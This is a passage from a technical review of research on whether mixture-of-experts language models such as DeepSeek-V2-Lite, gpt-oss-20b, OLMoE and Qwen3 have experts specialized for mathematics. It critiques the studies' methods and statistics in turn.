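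They first compared six tasks: mathematics, code, understanding commands for home appliances, summarizing customer calls, predicting legal judgments and translating Cherokee into English. For each task, they found the six most-used experts per layer in each of two separate text samples. Samples from the same task shared nearly all six experts, while samples from different tasks shared almost none. Two random sets of six experts out of 64 would share 6 × 6 / 64 ≈ 0.56 on average, so the most-used experts for different tasks overlapped no more than would be expected by chance.

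This is the clearest separation in any of these early studies, but the tasks also used very different tokens. The appliance commands, customer calls and legal cases were in Chinese, the translation task was partly in Cherokee script, and the mathematics problems were in English. A router that followed only tokens would also have sent these texts to different experts. Comparing mathematics with English text about another quantitative subject would have been a harder test.

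Wang, Chen and colleagues chose which experts to train by scoring each one either by its average gate value on the task or by its share of the router's choices. In every layer, they took the highest-scoring experts until their combined score passed a threshold. This gave an average of 2 to 15 experts per layer, depending on the task, with mathematics at the lower end. They trained these experts on mathematics problems and froze the rest of the model. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, including when they trained the same number of randomly chosen experts instead.

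| Part of the model trained | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.6 | 55.9 |
| Experts selected by gate value | 23.2 | 64.9 |
| Random experts, same number | 21.5 | 61.7 |
| Experts selected by share of choices | 22.6 | 66.0 |
| Random experts, same number | 21.6 | 62.3 |
| Shared experts only | 22.7 | 64.5 |
| Everything | 23.4 | 66.4 |

Training a handful of selected experts worked almost as well as training the whole model, and better than training random experts, so the choice of experts mattered. But training random experts still produced between half and two thirds of the improvement. Training only the shared experts, which run on every token and have no preference for any subject, worked about as well as training the selected ones.

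For mathematics, then, it didn't matter very much which experts they trained, but it mattered a great deal for translation from Cherokee. Training the experts selected by gate value raised the model's score from 14.5 to 35.2, while training random ones raised it only to 14.8. One possible reason is that the model already had a fair amount of mathematical ability, which small changes in many places could bring out, whereas it had to learn Cherokee in the experts that receive Cherokee text.

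Wang, Chen and colleagues found better evidence of separation when they trained the model on the four tasks other than mathematics and code. Training all the parameters lowered the GSM8K score from 55.9 to an average of 40.3, while training only the experts selected for those tasks left it at about 55. So they could change the experts for law or translation considerably without damaging mathematics. However, they used a learning rate three times as high when they trained all the parameters, and the selected experts are a small part of the model, so smaller changes overall may explain some of the protection. Training random experts on the same tasks would have helped to settle this, but they report no such control for mathematics.

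None of these results shows that the selected experts could do mathematics alone, because the other experts were frozen, not removed, and the router could still pick any of them. When Wang, Chen and colleagues selected experts by share of choices, they set the threshold at 20%. The experts they trained therefore accounted for only about a fifth of the router's choices on mathematics problems, and the rest went to experts they hadn't trained.

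They also marked which tokens used the trained experts most. In mathematics problems, these were mainly numerals such as "3", "5", "6" and "7". In code, they were keywords such as "const". Antoine and colleagues found that routers concentrate numbers in a few experts even in ordinary English sentences, so the experts selected for mathematics may include many experts for numbers.

### Imitating a model with fewer, larger experts

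Wang, Chen and colleagues also tested whether their method depends on small experts. Ideally, they would have compared two models that differ only in expert size, but they had no such pair. Instead, they grouped the experts of DeepSeek-V2-Lite and made each group behave like one large expert.

They did this in several steps:

1. They ran text through the model and counted, for every pair of experts in a layer, how often the router picked both for the same token.
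2. Each expert then had a row of counts, one for every other expert. They calculated the similarity of two experts as the cosine similarity of their rows, which is high when the experts tend to run alongside the same partners.
3. They searched for the group of two or four experts with the highest average similarity, set it aside, and repeated the search on the remaining experts until every expert was in a group.
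4. They gave all the experts in a group the group's average routing score, so that the router had to choose them together. It still ran an eighth of the experts for each token.

With groups of four, the 64 routed experts become 16 blocks, which is roughly the older design that Dai and colleagues had criticized.

They then trained the grouped models on mathematics. As the groups grew, performance fell, and it fell more when they trained only selected experts than when they trained everything. They also had to train more experts, because selecting one useful expert meant selecting its whole group.

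This fits the idea that small experts let the router separate mathematics from other work more finely. But it doesn't test what a model with large experts would learn. DeepSeek-V2-Lite had learned to route to 64 separate experts, and the grouping forced it to run experts its router wouldn't have selected. A model trained with 16 large experts from the start would have adapted to them. Wang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they only simulated the comparison and tested a single model.

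### More experts or a more capable model

DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 256 routed experts per layer and runs 8 of them. In *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) tested whether the model's routing depends on what a word means. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, sometimes with the same meaning and sometimes with different ones. They asked the model to define the word in each sentence, then counted how many experts the two uses had in common.

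A model with 256 experts has less overlap by chance than a model with 8, so they adjusted the count:

score = (observed − expected) / (maximum − expected)

Two random choices of k experts out of N share k²/N experts on average. That is 64/256 = 0.25 experts for DeepSeek-R1 and 4/8 = 0.5 for Mixtral. If two uses of a word shared 4 of 8 experts in DeepSeek-R1, the score would be (4 − 0.25)/(8 − 0.25) ≈ 0.48.

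Words with different meanings shared fewer experts than words with the same meaning, and the gap was largest in the middle layers. This result is useful here because many mathematical terms, such as "root", "field" and "group", are also everyday words, and a router that uses only the token could not separate the two uses.

But Olson and colleagues also found a statistically significant gap in both Mixtral 8x7B and the larger Mixtral 8x22B, which have 8 experts per layer. The test statistic was 7.8 for the smaller Mixtral, 11.1 for the larger one and 12.1 for DeepSeek-R1, which has 256 experts per layer. Most of the increase therefore came with a larger model of the same design. Olson and colleagues describe this as an effect of scale, and say they can't separate the effect of the number of experts from that of DeepSeek's training.

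In a second experiment, they looked for experts that specialize in particular kinds of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 played a simulated science game in which it had to find how a crystal's resonance frequency depends on a property such as its density. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that finds recognizable features in a model's activations, on about 200,000 tokens of the model's reasoning. One feature was active on "Wait", "probably", "bet" and "attempt", words that suggest doubt about the current plan. The router sent most of these tokens to the same few experts.

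The experts that seem to form a group for second thoughts also keep appearing in Olson and colleagues' lists for unrelated features. Expert 15, for example, is regularly chosen for tokens related to "hypothesis", "UUID" (a kind of identifier) and "approach". It may simply be active throughout the game. The task involves fitting a line or a curve to data, but they didn't separate that from the rest of the reasoning, and they tested no mathematics text as such. Finding out whether DeepSeek-R1 needs particular experts for mathematics requires deleting them, as a later pruning study did.

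Comparisons of newer models also suggest that having more experts may not be enough to make them specialize. *DBES* (2026) measured specialization across domains in several large models. Alibaba's Qwen3 models had the most specialized experts and the best separation between domains. An updated DeepSeek-R1 scored lowest on specialization and spread every domain fairly evenly over its experts, even though it has twice as many routed experts per layer as Qwen3-235B-A22B. Load balancing may partly explain the difference, since Qwen3 balances over whole batches, which Qiu and colleagues found to encourage specialization by domain.

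Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral test on a newer model, using about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of The Pile, and found evidence that the model's experts do not correspond to those parts.

### One expert per token is not one expert for mathematics

Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2025), in *MoE Lens*, also studied the 16-billion-parameter DeepSeekMoE, using texts that included English books, French questions and GSM8K problems. The model runs 6 of its 64 routed experts per token, so an even spread would send 9.4% of the tokens to each. On all three kinds of text, a few experts received far more than that, and most experts showed little preference for any domain. They report that a very small number of experts handle more than half of the routing choices in a domain.

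They also found that running only the expert with the highest gate value for each token, instead of the usual six, raised perplexity (e to the power of the loss) by just 5%. In some layers, the hidden state with one expert had a cosine similarity of up to 0.95 with the hidden state with all six. They concluded from this that developers could prune the less essential experts.

The cosine similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because both hidden states include the state that entered the experts. Suppose that state has length 10, the top expert adds a vector of length 2, the other five together add another of length 2, and all three are at right angles to each other. The similarity would be 0.98, even though the other five contributed as much as the top one.

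The perplexity result is more convincing, but it doesn't favor a small set of mathematics experts. The top expert is the one the router scores highest for a given token in a given layer, so it may change with the next token. A model could use one expert at a time in each layer and still use all 64 over the course of a problem. Chaudhari and colleagues reduced the number of experts running at once, not the number the model has to keep in memory. They also report the 5% figure for three domains together, not for mathematics separately.

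### Turning up a mathematics expert

Another way to look for mathematics experts is to give one expert more influence and see whether the model gets better at mathematics. In *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, Do, Le and Tran (2026) tried this on ten models, including OLMoE, DeepSeek-MoE, gpt-oss-120b and several versions of Qwen3. They claim that all ten have at least one mathematics expert.

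They first estimated how much each token in a mathematics question affects the model's prediction error, and labelled the most influential ones as domain-specific and the others as common. Then they gave each expert a score:

g(e) = P(e | D) × [P(specific | e) − P(common | e)]

P(e | D) is how often the expert runs on text from domain D, and the bracket is the share of its tokens that are specific minus the share that are common. The researchers tripled the router's weight for the highest-scoring expert and tested each model on a tenth of the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question. Every model improved, by 3% to 45%.

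Unless some expert receives mostly specific tokens, the highest score can go to an expert that hardly takes part in mathematics. Between 15% and 50% of tokens count as specific, so the bracket is negative for many experts. An expert that runs on 20% of the tokens, 40% of them specific, scores 0.2 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.04. An expert that runs on only 1% of the tokens, 20% of them specific, scores higher, at 0.01 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −0.006.

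The test also compared each model only with its original version. Do and colleagues would have had a stronger case if they had boosted a random expert, or one chosen for biology, and found that mathematics did not improve. A gain of 3% on a tenth of one subject's questions could easily be due to chance. A gain of 45% probably isn't, but the original routing may have worked badly on this exam, in which case several different changes could have helped.

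There is some evidence for this worry. *Ban&Pick* (2025) identifies separate groups of key experts in Qwen3 for mathematics, code and general reasoning. Boosting only the general-reasoning group raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, by 1.33 points. That is a small gain on an exam with 30 problems, but the same boost raised scores on graduate-level science questions by 3.53 points and on a coding test by 1.22. *Ban&Pick* attributes this to reasoning skills that carry over between subjects. Researchers can therefore improve a model's mathematics by boosting experts they did not select for mathematics.

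## The view that every expert serves several domains

If boosting experts for general reasoning can improve a model's mathematics, some experts probably contribute to more than one subject. Several researchers go further and think that almost every expert does. They have different ideas about what an expert does instead of specializing in a subject:

- It handles a bundle of small, unrelated features of text, such as words for injuries and names of electronic components.
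- It performs a narrow operation that many subjects need, such as closing brackets.
- It belongs either to a small core that does much of the work in every subject, or to a large periphery that does little.

The answer matters to anyone who wants to extract a mathematics model from a larger one. If each expert handles several unrelated domains, the mathematics model may need nearly all the experts in a layer. If each expert performs a particular operation, the model may need only the experts whose operations occur in mathematical text. If all domains share a common core of experts, the model would need that core and any other experts that mathematics uses.

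### Bundles of unrelated features

Lasy and colleagues start from the fact that text contains far more fine-grained categories, which they call micro-domains, than a layer has experts. Medical text, for example, might consist of micro-domains such as anatomy, diseases and procedures. Some experts therefore have to handle several micro-domains, and two hypotheses describe how these are grouped. Under the Domain Specialization Hypothesis, similar micro-domains share an expert, so one expert might handle fractions, integrals and proofs. Under the Superposed Specialization Hypothesis, which Lasy and colleagues defend, each expert handles largely unrelated micro-domains.

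One argument for this view concerns interference. Neural networks can store more features than they have neurons by letting several features share the same neurons, which is called superposition. This works well when the features rarely occur together, but features that share neurons are hard to distinguish when they are active on the same token. Fractions and integrals often appear in the same formula, so an expert that handled both would constantly have this problem. An expert that handled fractions and cooking herbs would hardly ever have it. The router can therefore reduce interference by sending unrelated things to the same expert.

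But this argument covers only the drawback of putting related features together. Doing so could also help, because an expert might use the same computation for an exponent in a fraction and an exponent in an integral. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens that have similar content or tokens that need similar processing.

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) provides limited evidence on this view. It reports on toy models with 10 experts and 100 artificial features. In most cases, experts that gave some features a clean representation of their own ran less often on arbitrary input and much more often when those features were present. Experts can therefore specialize in particular features, but artificial features have no meaning, so the experiment can't show whether an expert would group fractions with integrals or with an unrelated topic such as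 herbs.

Lasy and colleagues also argue that load balancing over a few sequences at a time mixes subjects within experts. It spreads each subject across all the experts in a layer, so each expert receives some mathematics, some law and some fiction during training. It is unclear how far this applies to gpt-oss, one of the two model families they tested, because OpenAI hasn't reported the batch size.

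### Twenty features for each expert

To test their hypothesis, Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break hidden states down into features. They had 131,072 features for each tested layer of gpt-oss-20b and 32,768 for each tested layer of OLMoE. They then looked for the features that do most to make the router pick a given expert:

1. For each token, they calculated the expert's margin, which is its logit minus the logit it has to beat. In a layer that runs 4 experts, that is the fourth-highest logit among the other experts.
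2. They estimated how far the margin would fall if they removed each feature.
3. They scored each feature by how much more it supported the expert on tokens where the router picked that expert than on other tokens.
4. They assigned each feature to at most one expert, preferring the one for which it had the highest score, and took the top 20 features for each expert.
5. A language model described each feature, based on the passages that activated it most. They sorted the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters and counted how many clusters each expert's 20 features fell into.

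If an expert serves a single domain, its 20 features should all fall in one cluster. If the features were assigned at random to 50 clusters of equal size, the expected number of distinct clusters would be 50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6. The average was 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE.

The experts are therefore much closer to random bundles than to pure domain experts, though their features are somewhat more related than random ones. How much more is unclear, because real clusters vary in size. If 5 of the 50 clusters contained half of all the features, an expert with randomly assigned features would span only about 13.4 clusters on average.

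The descriptions of individual experts also seem to combine several subjects. Lasy and colleagues describe a randomly selected expert, expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, that responds to words about bruises and other injuries, to code and mathematical expressions, to the ends of brand names, and to diodes and resistors. Another expert handles both C/C++ preprocessor directives and herbs and spices.

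A count of 1 is a stricter standard than most people would apply to a mathematics expert. Numerals, LaTeX commands, geometry and statistics could easily fall into four different clusters, so an expert that did nothing but mathematics might have a count of 4 or 5. That is still far below 11, so the result is good evidence that most experts in these layers aren't purely mathematical.

This result is weaker evidence against a group of mathematics experts, because step 4 credits each feature to only one expert and fills the others' lists with different features. The router of gpt-oss-20b picks four experts per token, so a feature such as "inside an equation" could support several at once. If four experts in a layer worked together on mathematics, the procedure would divide the mathematical features among them, which could make each expert look more mixed than it is.

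Lasy and colleagues also predicted routing better when they used more features. In layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, their prediction score rose from 0.280 with one active feature per token to 0.789 with 128. They take this as a sign that routing depends on many distinct concepts. But mathematics also consists of many concepts, so a router with a mathematics expert should show the same pattern.

### Strong preferences in a few experts

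Lasy and colleagues repeated Mixtral's test on The Pile with gpt-oss-20b, calculating the routing preference of every expert in layers 4, 12 and 20 for each of the 16 parts. Most preferences were close to 1, but some of the experts they selected at random for illustration had much higher preferences for particular parts, such as ArXiv or GitHub.

Proponents of this view argue that if each part had its own experts, most preferences would be near zero and a few would be many times higher than 1. This is right about a layer in which each expert serves one part and ignores the rest, but it doesn't rule out a layer with a few experts that strongly prefer one part.

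Suppose two of the 32 experts in a layer have a preference of 4 for ArXiv, and every expert carries the average load of 12.5% of tokens. Each of these two experts receives 4 × 12.5% = 50% of the ArXiv tokens, so together they fill an average of one of the four places for each ArXiv token. The other 30 experts share the remaining three places equally, so each receives 10% of the ArXiv tokens and has a preference of 0.8. A plot of all the preferences would show nearly everything close to 1, as the paper's plot does, even though the layer had two strong ArXiv experts.

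The spikes could belong to experts like these, though it would take further tests to find out whether they matter for mathematics.

### Features predict routing better than tokens

If routing depended only on tokens, the current token would be enough to predict which experts the router picks. Lasy and colleagues compared predictions from the current token, from the current and previous tokens, and from sparse autoencoder features. They scored the predictions by F1, which combines the share of predicted selections that are correct with the share of actual selections that were predicted, and has a maximum of 1.

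| Model and layer | Current token | Current and previous token | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, layer 4 | 0.472 | 0.535 | 0.569 |
| gpt-oss-20b, layer 8 | 0.442 | 0.511 | 0.702 |
| gpt-oss-20b, layer 12 | 0.296 | 0.356 | 0.730 |
| gpt-oss-20b, layer 16 | 0.343 | 0.406 | 0.439 |
| gpt-oss-20b, layer 20 | 0.369 | 0.411 | 0.789 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B, layer 11 | 0.564 | 0.633 | 0.740 |

In the middle layers of gpt-oss-20b, the token alone predicts the route poorly. In layer 4, it predicts the route nearly as well as the features do, which fits the finding that early routing depends more on token identity. The low score for features in layer 16 is probably related to the autoencoder, which reconstructs hidden states worst there. A simpler method that used the 128 highest values in the hidden state scored 0.559 in that layer.

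OLMoE's routing is easier to predict from tokens than gpt-oss-20b's, which is consistent with OLMoE having experts for religious words and place names. The features still predict OLMoE's routing better than tokens do, but the gap is less than half as large as in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b.

These results count against the strict token view, but they don't favor bundles over domains. The features could include signs that a text is mathematical, which the router might use to send mathematics to a particular group of experts.

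### Experts as narrow operations

*The Expert Strikes Back* instead describes most experts as having a single job that is much narrower than a subject. The expert in OLMoE that closes LaTeX brackets is an example. If this account is right, experts serve several domains because brackets, conjunctions and word endings occur in all of them.

The researchers based this on automatic descriptions of experts. They ranked passages by the expert's largest contribution to any token, measured as its gate value times the length of its output vector, because an expert that the router picks may still add almost nothing to the hidden state. They gave a language model the 20 highest-ranked passages and the tokens that the expert's output made most likely, and asked for a one-sentence label. A language model then used the label to try to distinguish 10 passages in which the expert was active from 10 in which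 other experts in the layer were active. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8. The researchers did this for every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B.

They sorted the labels into four types:

| Type | Expert | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Word formation | OLMoE, layer 1, expert 57 | Continues chemical and biological terms after endings such as "-amine" |
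| Grammar | ERNIE, layer 15, expert 0 | Continues phrases after words such as "and" and "or" |
| Subject matter | OLMoE, layer 4, expert 3 | Continues patents and legal documents |
| Formatting | OLMoE, layer 15, expert 17 | Closes LaTeX brackets |

The researchers acknowledge that the patent expert is close to what most people would call a domain expert. Some experts are even narrower. One in Qwen3 handles the provinces, counties and districts of Iran, and one in OLMoE completes the rules of role-playing games. Since models can have experts this narrow, it seems possible in principle for a model to have one for integrals.

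These tidy labels are hard to reconcile with the bundles that Lasy and colleagues found, even though both studies included OLMoE. Much of the difference comes from how they chose their test passages. *The Expert Strikes Back* tested labels on the passages in which the expert was most active, while Lasy and colleagues used any passages in which the router picked the expert. An expert could have one main function and many minor ones, and the first test would detect only the main one.

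The scores aren't comparable either, because the tests used different proportions of active passages. With 10 active and 10 inactive passages, a judge who always answered "active" would get an F1 score of 0.67. Lasy and colleagues used 15 active and 85 inactive passages, where the same strategy would score 0.26. Labels they generated with the method of *The Expert Strikes Back* averaged 0.383 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.305 for OLMoE on this test. In OLMoE, 19% of the experts had labels so narrow that they scored zero. Labels based on Lasy and colleagues' own method scored 0.49 and 0.60, so even descriptions that list many features miss much of what experts do.

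An expert's minor jobs matter to someone who wants to remove it. Deleting the expert that closes LaTeX brackets could also harm a model in ways that the expert's label doesn't suggest.

### Whether the labels identify causes

*The Expert Strikes Back* also tested whether experts affect the output as their labels imply. The study picked 10 random experts from each of three layers of OLMoE and used a language model to write 20 test sentences for each expert, based only on its label. Each sentence had a trigger word, on which the expert should run, and a target word that the expert should make more likely. In a sentence about the elephant in the room, for example, "the" was the trigger and "room" was the target. The study then ranked all 64 experts in the layer by how much each contributed directly to the target word's score.

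In most cases, the expert ranked first or among the top eight. But OLMoE runs only eight of its 64 experts on each token, so the other 56 contribute nothing. A top-eight rank therefore shows little more than that the router picked the expert and the expert didn't make the target less likely.

As a control, the researchers used sentences written for other experts, and the router didn't pick the expert in 80% of cases. That is also unremarkable, since the router skips the average OLMoE expert for 87.5% of tokens. More usefully, the router usually did pick the expert on sentences written for it, so the labels do identify some text that the expert handles. But the researchers didn't remove any experts in this test, so it doesn't show whether writing a correct formula requires the expert that closes brackets.

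### Scoring what experts receive and produce

Labels depend on a language model's judgment, so *The Expert Strikes Back* adds a numerical measure. The researchers grouped the model's vocabulary into clusters of similar tokens, with 10 clusters for broad topics and up to 5,000 for narrow ones. They compared each expert's distribution over the clusters with the average for its layer, across a million tokens.

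The routing score uses the tokens that the expert receives. The functional score uses the tokens that the expert's output makes more likely. Both are based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which in its usual form is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

where P is the expert's distribution, Q is the layer's, and M is the average of the two. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they have nothing in common.

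In OLMoE, the routing score had two peaks, one in the early layers and a higher one in the middle. The functional score rose sharply in the late layers, and rose much more with 5,000 clusters than with 10. The researchers concluded that experts in the late layers perform narrow tasks and don't represent broad domains.

The gap between 5,000 clusters and 10 is weaker evidence for this view than it seems. Merging clusters cannot raise the divergence, because it hides differences within the merged clusters. The researchers formed each set of clusters separately, so this doesn't apply exactly, but one would still expect a higher divergence with more clusters. Even an expert for all of mathematics would probably have a higher divergence with 5,000 clusters than with 10.

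The low scores with 10 clusters are more relevant, but they don't rule out mathematics experts either. Suppose there were only two clusters, mathematical tokens and everything else. If mathematics made up 10% of the layer's tokens and 30% of the expert's, the expert's routing preference would be 3, but its divergence would be only about 0.05. And because the clusters group tokens rather than texts, the scores don't reflect context, which is also a weakness of lists of an expert's most common tokens.

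These results are compatible with narrow experts forming a group that serves mathematics. The group could include experts that close brackets, continue numbers and complete the names of theorems. Many of them would also be useful for physics papers and financial reports, so removing the group would harm more than mathematics. A model that kept only this group might still be able to do mathematics.

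It is also unclear whether better models have more specialized experts. *Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* uses sparse autoencoder features to define a Semantic Specialization Index, which measures how far experts specialize by meaning. Specialization didn't increase steadily as the model improved during training. A more capable model may therefore have less specialized experts than a weaker one.

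### A common core of experts

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that specialization of any kind is rarer than most researchers believe. They claim that the same few experts dominate in every subject, and they call these experts a standing committee. They looked for it in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, as follows:

1. They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU into nine domains. One was mathematics, including algebra, geometry, probability and statistics. Others were physics, the humanities, and business and law.
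2. They ran the questions through each model and recorded the routing probabilities at the last token of each question. Then they averaged these for each domain and layer.
3. They ranked the experts in each layer separately for each domain. An expert became a candidate if it was among the top k in at least eight of the nine domains, where k is the number of experts that the model runs per token.
4. They dropped any candidate that another candidate beat both on average rank and on how little its rank varied between domains. The remaining experts were the committee.

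Different domains had nearly the same top experts. The average overlap between two domains, measured as the number of experts in both top sets divided by the number in either, was about 0.87 in all three models. For sets of eight, that is about seven and a half shared experts. The lowest overlap was 0.53, in Qwen3, which means five or six shared experts out of eight.

This leaves room for an average of less than one mathematics expert per layer among the most-used experts. Wang, Xu and colleagues give no separate figure for mathematics, so mathematics could differ more from the other domains than they do from each other.

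The committees had between one and five members. In layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 routed experts received 70.5% of the routing weight. That share is high partly because the model runs only six routed experts per token. If the router picked the same four each time and weighted all six equally, the four would receive 67%. The averages over all layers, calculated from the figures that Wang, Xu and colleagues list for each layer, look similar.

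| Model | Experts run | Average committee size | Average share of routing weight | Share with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 1.7 | 26% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 2.3 | 43% | 39% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 2.5 | 36% | 32% |

The committee members receive only slightly more routing weight than the other experts that run alongside them. In all three models, most of the weight in an average layer goes to experts outside the committee. The committee receives most of the weight only in some layers, although Wang, Xu and colleagues describe it as capturing the majority.

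They also calculated the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if all experts receive the same weight and close to 1 if one expert receives all of it. It was 0.90 for OLMoE, 0.92 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.95 for Qwen3. If the router always picked the same k out of N experts and weighted them equally, the coefficient would be 1 − k/N, or 0.88, 0.91 and 0.94 respectively. So nearly all of the inequality could come from the router picking the same experts for every question.

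### Why the questions share their experts

The question format may explain this. People usually give language models multiple-choice exams in a fixed template that ends with the same words, such as "Answer:". If Wang, Xu and colleagues used one, the last token was the same in every question and always introduced a letter from A to D. Even in a model with excellent mathematics experts, the router might send that token to the same experts after an algebra question as after a history question.

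Results from the same model with other text support this explanation. Wang, Chen and colleagues at DeepSeek counted which experts DeepSeek-V2-Lite used most over whole texts, and found almost no overlap between those used for mathematics and those used for tasks such as legal judgments. Their tasks differed in language and vocabulary, which exaggerates the separation. Looking only at the last token of an exam question probably makes the overlap seem larger than it is. A fairer experiment would compare the experts used for all the tokens of English questions in different subjects.

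To check that committees aren't limited to exams, Wang, Xu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages, which they sorted into four groups. They again found small committees, with one to four experts in each of the 14 layers they report. Only 8 of the 28 places on these committees went to experts from the same layer's exam committee. About one would be expected by chance, so there is some continuity, but not enough to call it the same core for all text. The web text wasn't divided by subject, so it provides no information about mathematics.

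The number of experts that run per token also affects the result. When Wang, Xu and colleagues reduced it from 8 to 6 in OLMoE, only 39% of the original committee members remained on the new committees. With 4, only 17% remained.

### What the core does

Wang, Xu and colleagues found that in OLMoE and Qwen3, words such as "What", "Which" and "Suppose" went to the same committee members across domains, as did question marks and common words such as "the" and "in". Chemical symbols, biomedical terms and financial jargon went to many different experts, depending on the context. The researchers infer that the committee handles grammar and the structure of reasoning, while the other experts supply knowledge of particular subjects.

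This was a small case study, but it describes a model that could well have mathematics experts. They would be in the periphery, and the core would do for them roughly what a shared expert does in DeepSeek's designs. The method may even require some difference between domains, because it includes only domains whose questions have routing probabilities clearly closer to each other than to those of other domains. All nine domains appear to have met this condition, since some experts were among the top choices in all nine.

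To find out whether the model needs the committee, Wang, Xu and colleagues blocked its members in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. The router's weight went to the remaining experts instead. These are the results on MMLU for three of the layers:

| Layer blocked | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 58% | 3% |
| 2 | 12% | 52% | 36% |
| 10 | 9% | 55% | 36% |
| 26 | 3% | 59% | 38% |

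The committee in layer 10 had only one member, so blocking a single routed expert seems to have ruined the model's performance. But the model probably lost the ability to state its choice in the expected form, rather than its knowledge of the subjects. A model with no knowledge of any subject that could still choose a letter would get about a quarter of its answers right by guessing. With the committee in layer 26 blocked, only about 5% of the answers the model gave were right. This would make sense if the committee produces the letter at the last token.

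Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare blocking the committee with blocking random experts or other experts that run equally often. Without that comparison, it isn't clear that the committee is special. They also don't report the effect on mathematics separately.

Selecting experts for mathematics by how often they run will also include the core, if there is one. The selected experts may then perform well partly because the core is useful for every subject. Comparing them with experts selected for another subject would show how much of their performance is due to the core.

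### Specific groups of unspecific experts

Even if every expert serves several domains, a combination of experts could be specific to one. Each layer of gpt-oss-20b can route a token to any of 35,960 sets of 4 experts, and the number of possible paths through several layers is far larger. Lasy and colleagues suggest that these sets and paths may be easier to interpret than single experts.

*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) supports this with an analysis of about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text. In gpt-oss-20b, tokens that followed the same path through layers 8 to 16 tended to have related meanings, whatever the language. One path included "cholesterol", "sugar", the Spanish word for fat and the Chinese term for blood lipids. Another included brand names such as Adidas and McDonald. Token identity can't explain these groups, because the words have little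 in common except their meaning.

The groups needn't correspond to subjects that people would name. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue that there is no reason to expect the router's measure of similarity to match a human one unless training includes an explicit objective for it. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) also distinguishes paths that concern format, such as the one for the colon in clock times, from paths that concern a topic, such as religion or money. Mathematical text presumably uses both kinds, so "mathematics" would correspond to many paths.

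Mathematics may need many of a layer's experts even if its path through them is distinctive. Suppose mathematics consists of 20 micro-domains, and each uses 4 of the 32 experts in a layer, chosen independently at random. The chance that none of them uses a particular expert is (28/32)²⁰ ≈ 0.07, so mathematics needs about 30 of the 32 experts. In a layer that runs 8 of 256 experts, the chance is (248/256)²⁰ ≈ 0.53, so mathematics needs only about 120. With many small experts, removing half of them might therefore not affect mathematics, even if each expert were a random bundle of features.

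The number of experts mathematics needs depends heavily on how many micro-domains it contains. With 100 micro-domains instead of 20, it would need about 245 of the 256 experts. It would need fewer if related micro-domains tended to share experts, and the cluster counts of 11.3 and 10.8, both below the random level, suggest that they do to some extent.

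## Does the router respond to mathematics or to its symbols?

A router that responds only to tokens can seem to recognize mathematics, as in the example of the expert for equals signs. The tokens can be words as well as symbols. Hu and colleagues found words like "average" and "percent" among the tokens most often sent to mathematics experts.

An expert can also look mathematical when it handles several kinds of token. Suppose the router picks it for 90% of equals signs, 60% of newlines and 10% of all other tokens, whatever text they appear in. The token frequencies in the table are invented but plausible.

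| Token | Router picks the expert for | Share of mathematics | Adds | Share of prose | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "=" | 90% | 8% | 7.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Newline | 60% | 6% | 3.6% | 2% | 1.2% |
| All others | 10% | 86% | 8.6% | 97.9% | 9.8% |
| Total | | 100% | 19.4% | 100% | 11.1% |

The expert receives 19.4% of the tokens in mathematics and 11.1% in prose, so it looks like a mathematics expert even though the subject doesn't affect the routing. Xue and colleagues explained expert 21 in OpenMoE this way. The same problem affects anyone who uses mathematical text to decide which experts to keep.

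To correct for this, one can take the rate at which the router picks the expert for each token in prose and calculate what share of mathematics the expert would receive at those rates. Here that share is 19.4%, exactly what the expert does receive. If it received 30% instead, the other 10.6 points would have to come from the context. The correction doesn't work for LaTeX commands, because they hardly occur in prose, and routing preference doesn't include this correction.

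### The same tokens in different text

Lasy and colleagues found that tokens alone predict routing poorly in the middle layers of gpt-oss-20b, so something else must influence it there. Comparing the same tokens in different kinds of text can test whether subject matter affects routing.

Zhou and colleagues made this comparison for the most important neurons in each kind of text, and most of the difference between domains remained. Their nine groups of text, two of them mathematical, shared only 6 to 11 distinct tokens, depending on the model. These were presumably punctuation marks and similar tokens, since they had to occur in Chinese text and code as well as in mathematics.

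In Qwen3-30B-A3B, two samples from the same group shared 66% of their top neurons with all tokens included, and samples from different groups shared 16%. With only the common tokens, the figures were 72% and 29%. The gap shrank from 50 points to 43, which is 86% of its original size. Across the six models, the gap with only the common tokens was between 74% and 91% of its original size.

These figures are averages over all nine groups, and mathematics could differ from the average. They also don't isolate the router, because a neuron's score depends both on whether the router sends tokens to its expert and on how strongly the neuron responds to them. A comma in a proof and a comma in a chat could go to the same expert and activate different neurons there. Zhou and colleagues found that different kinds of text use mostly different neurons even within the experts they share.

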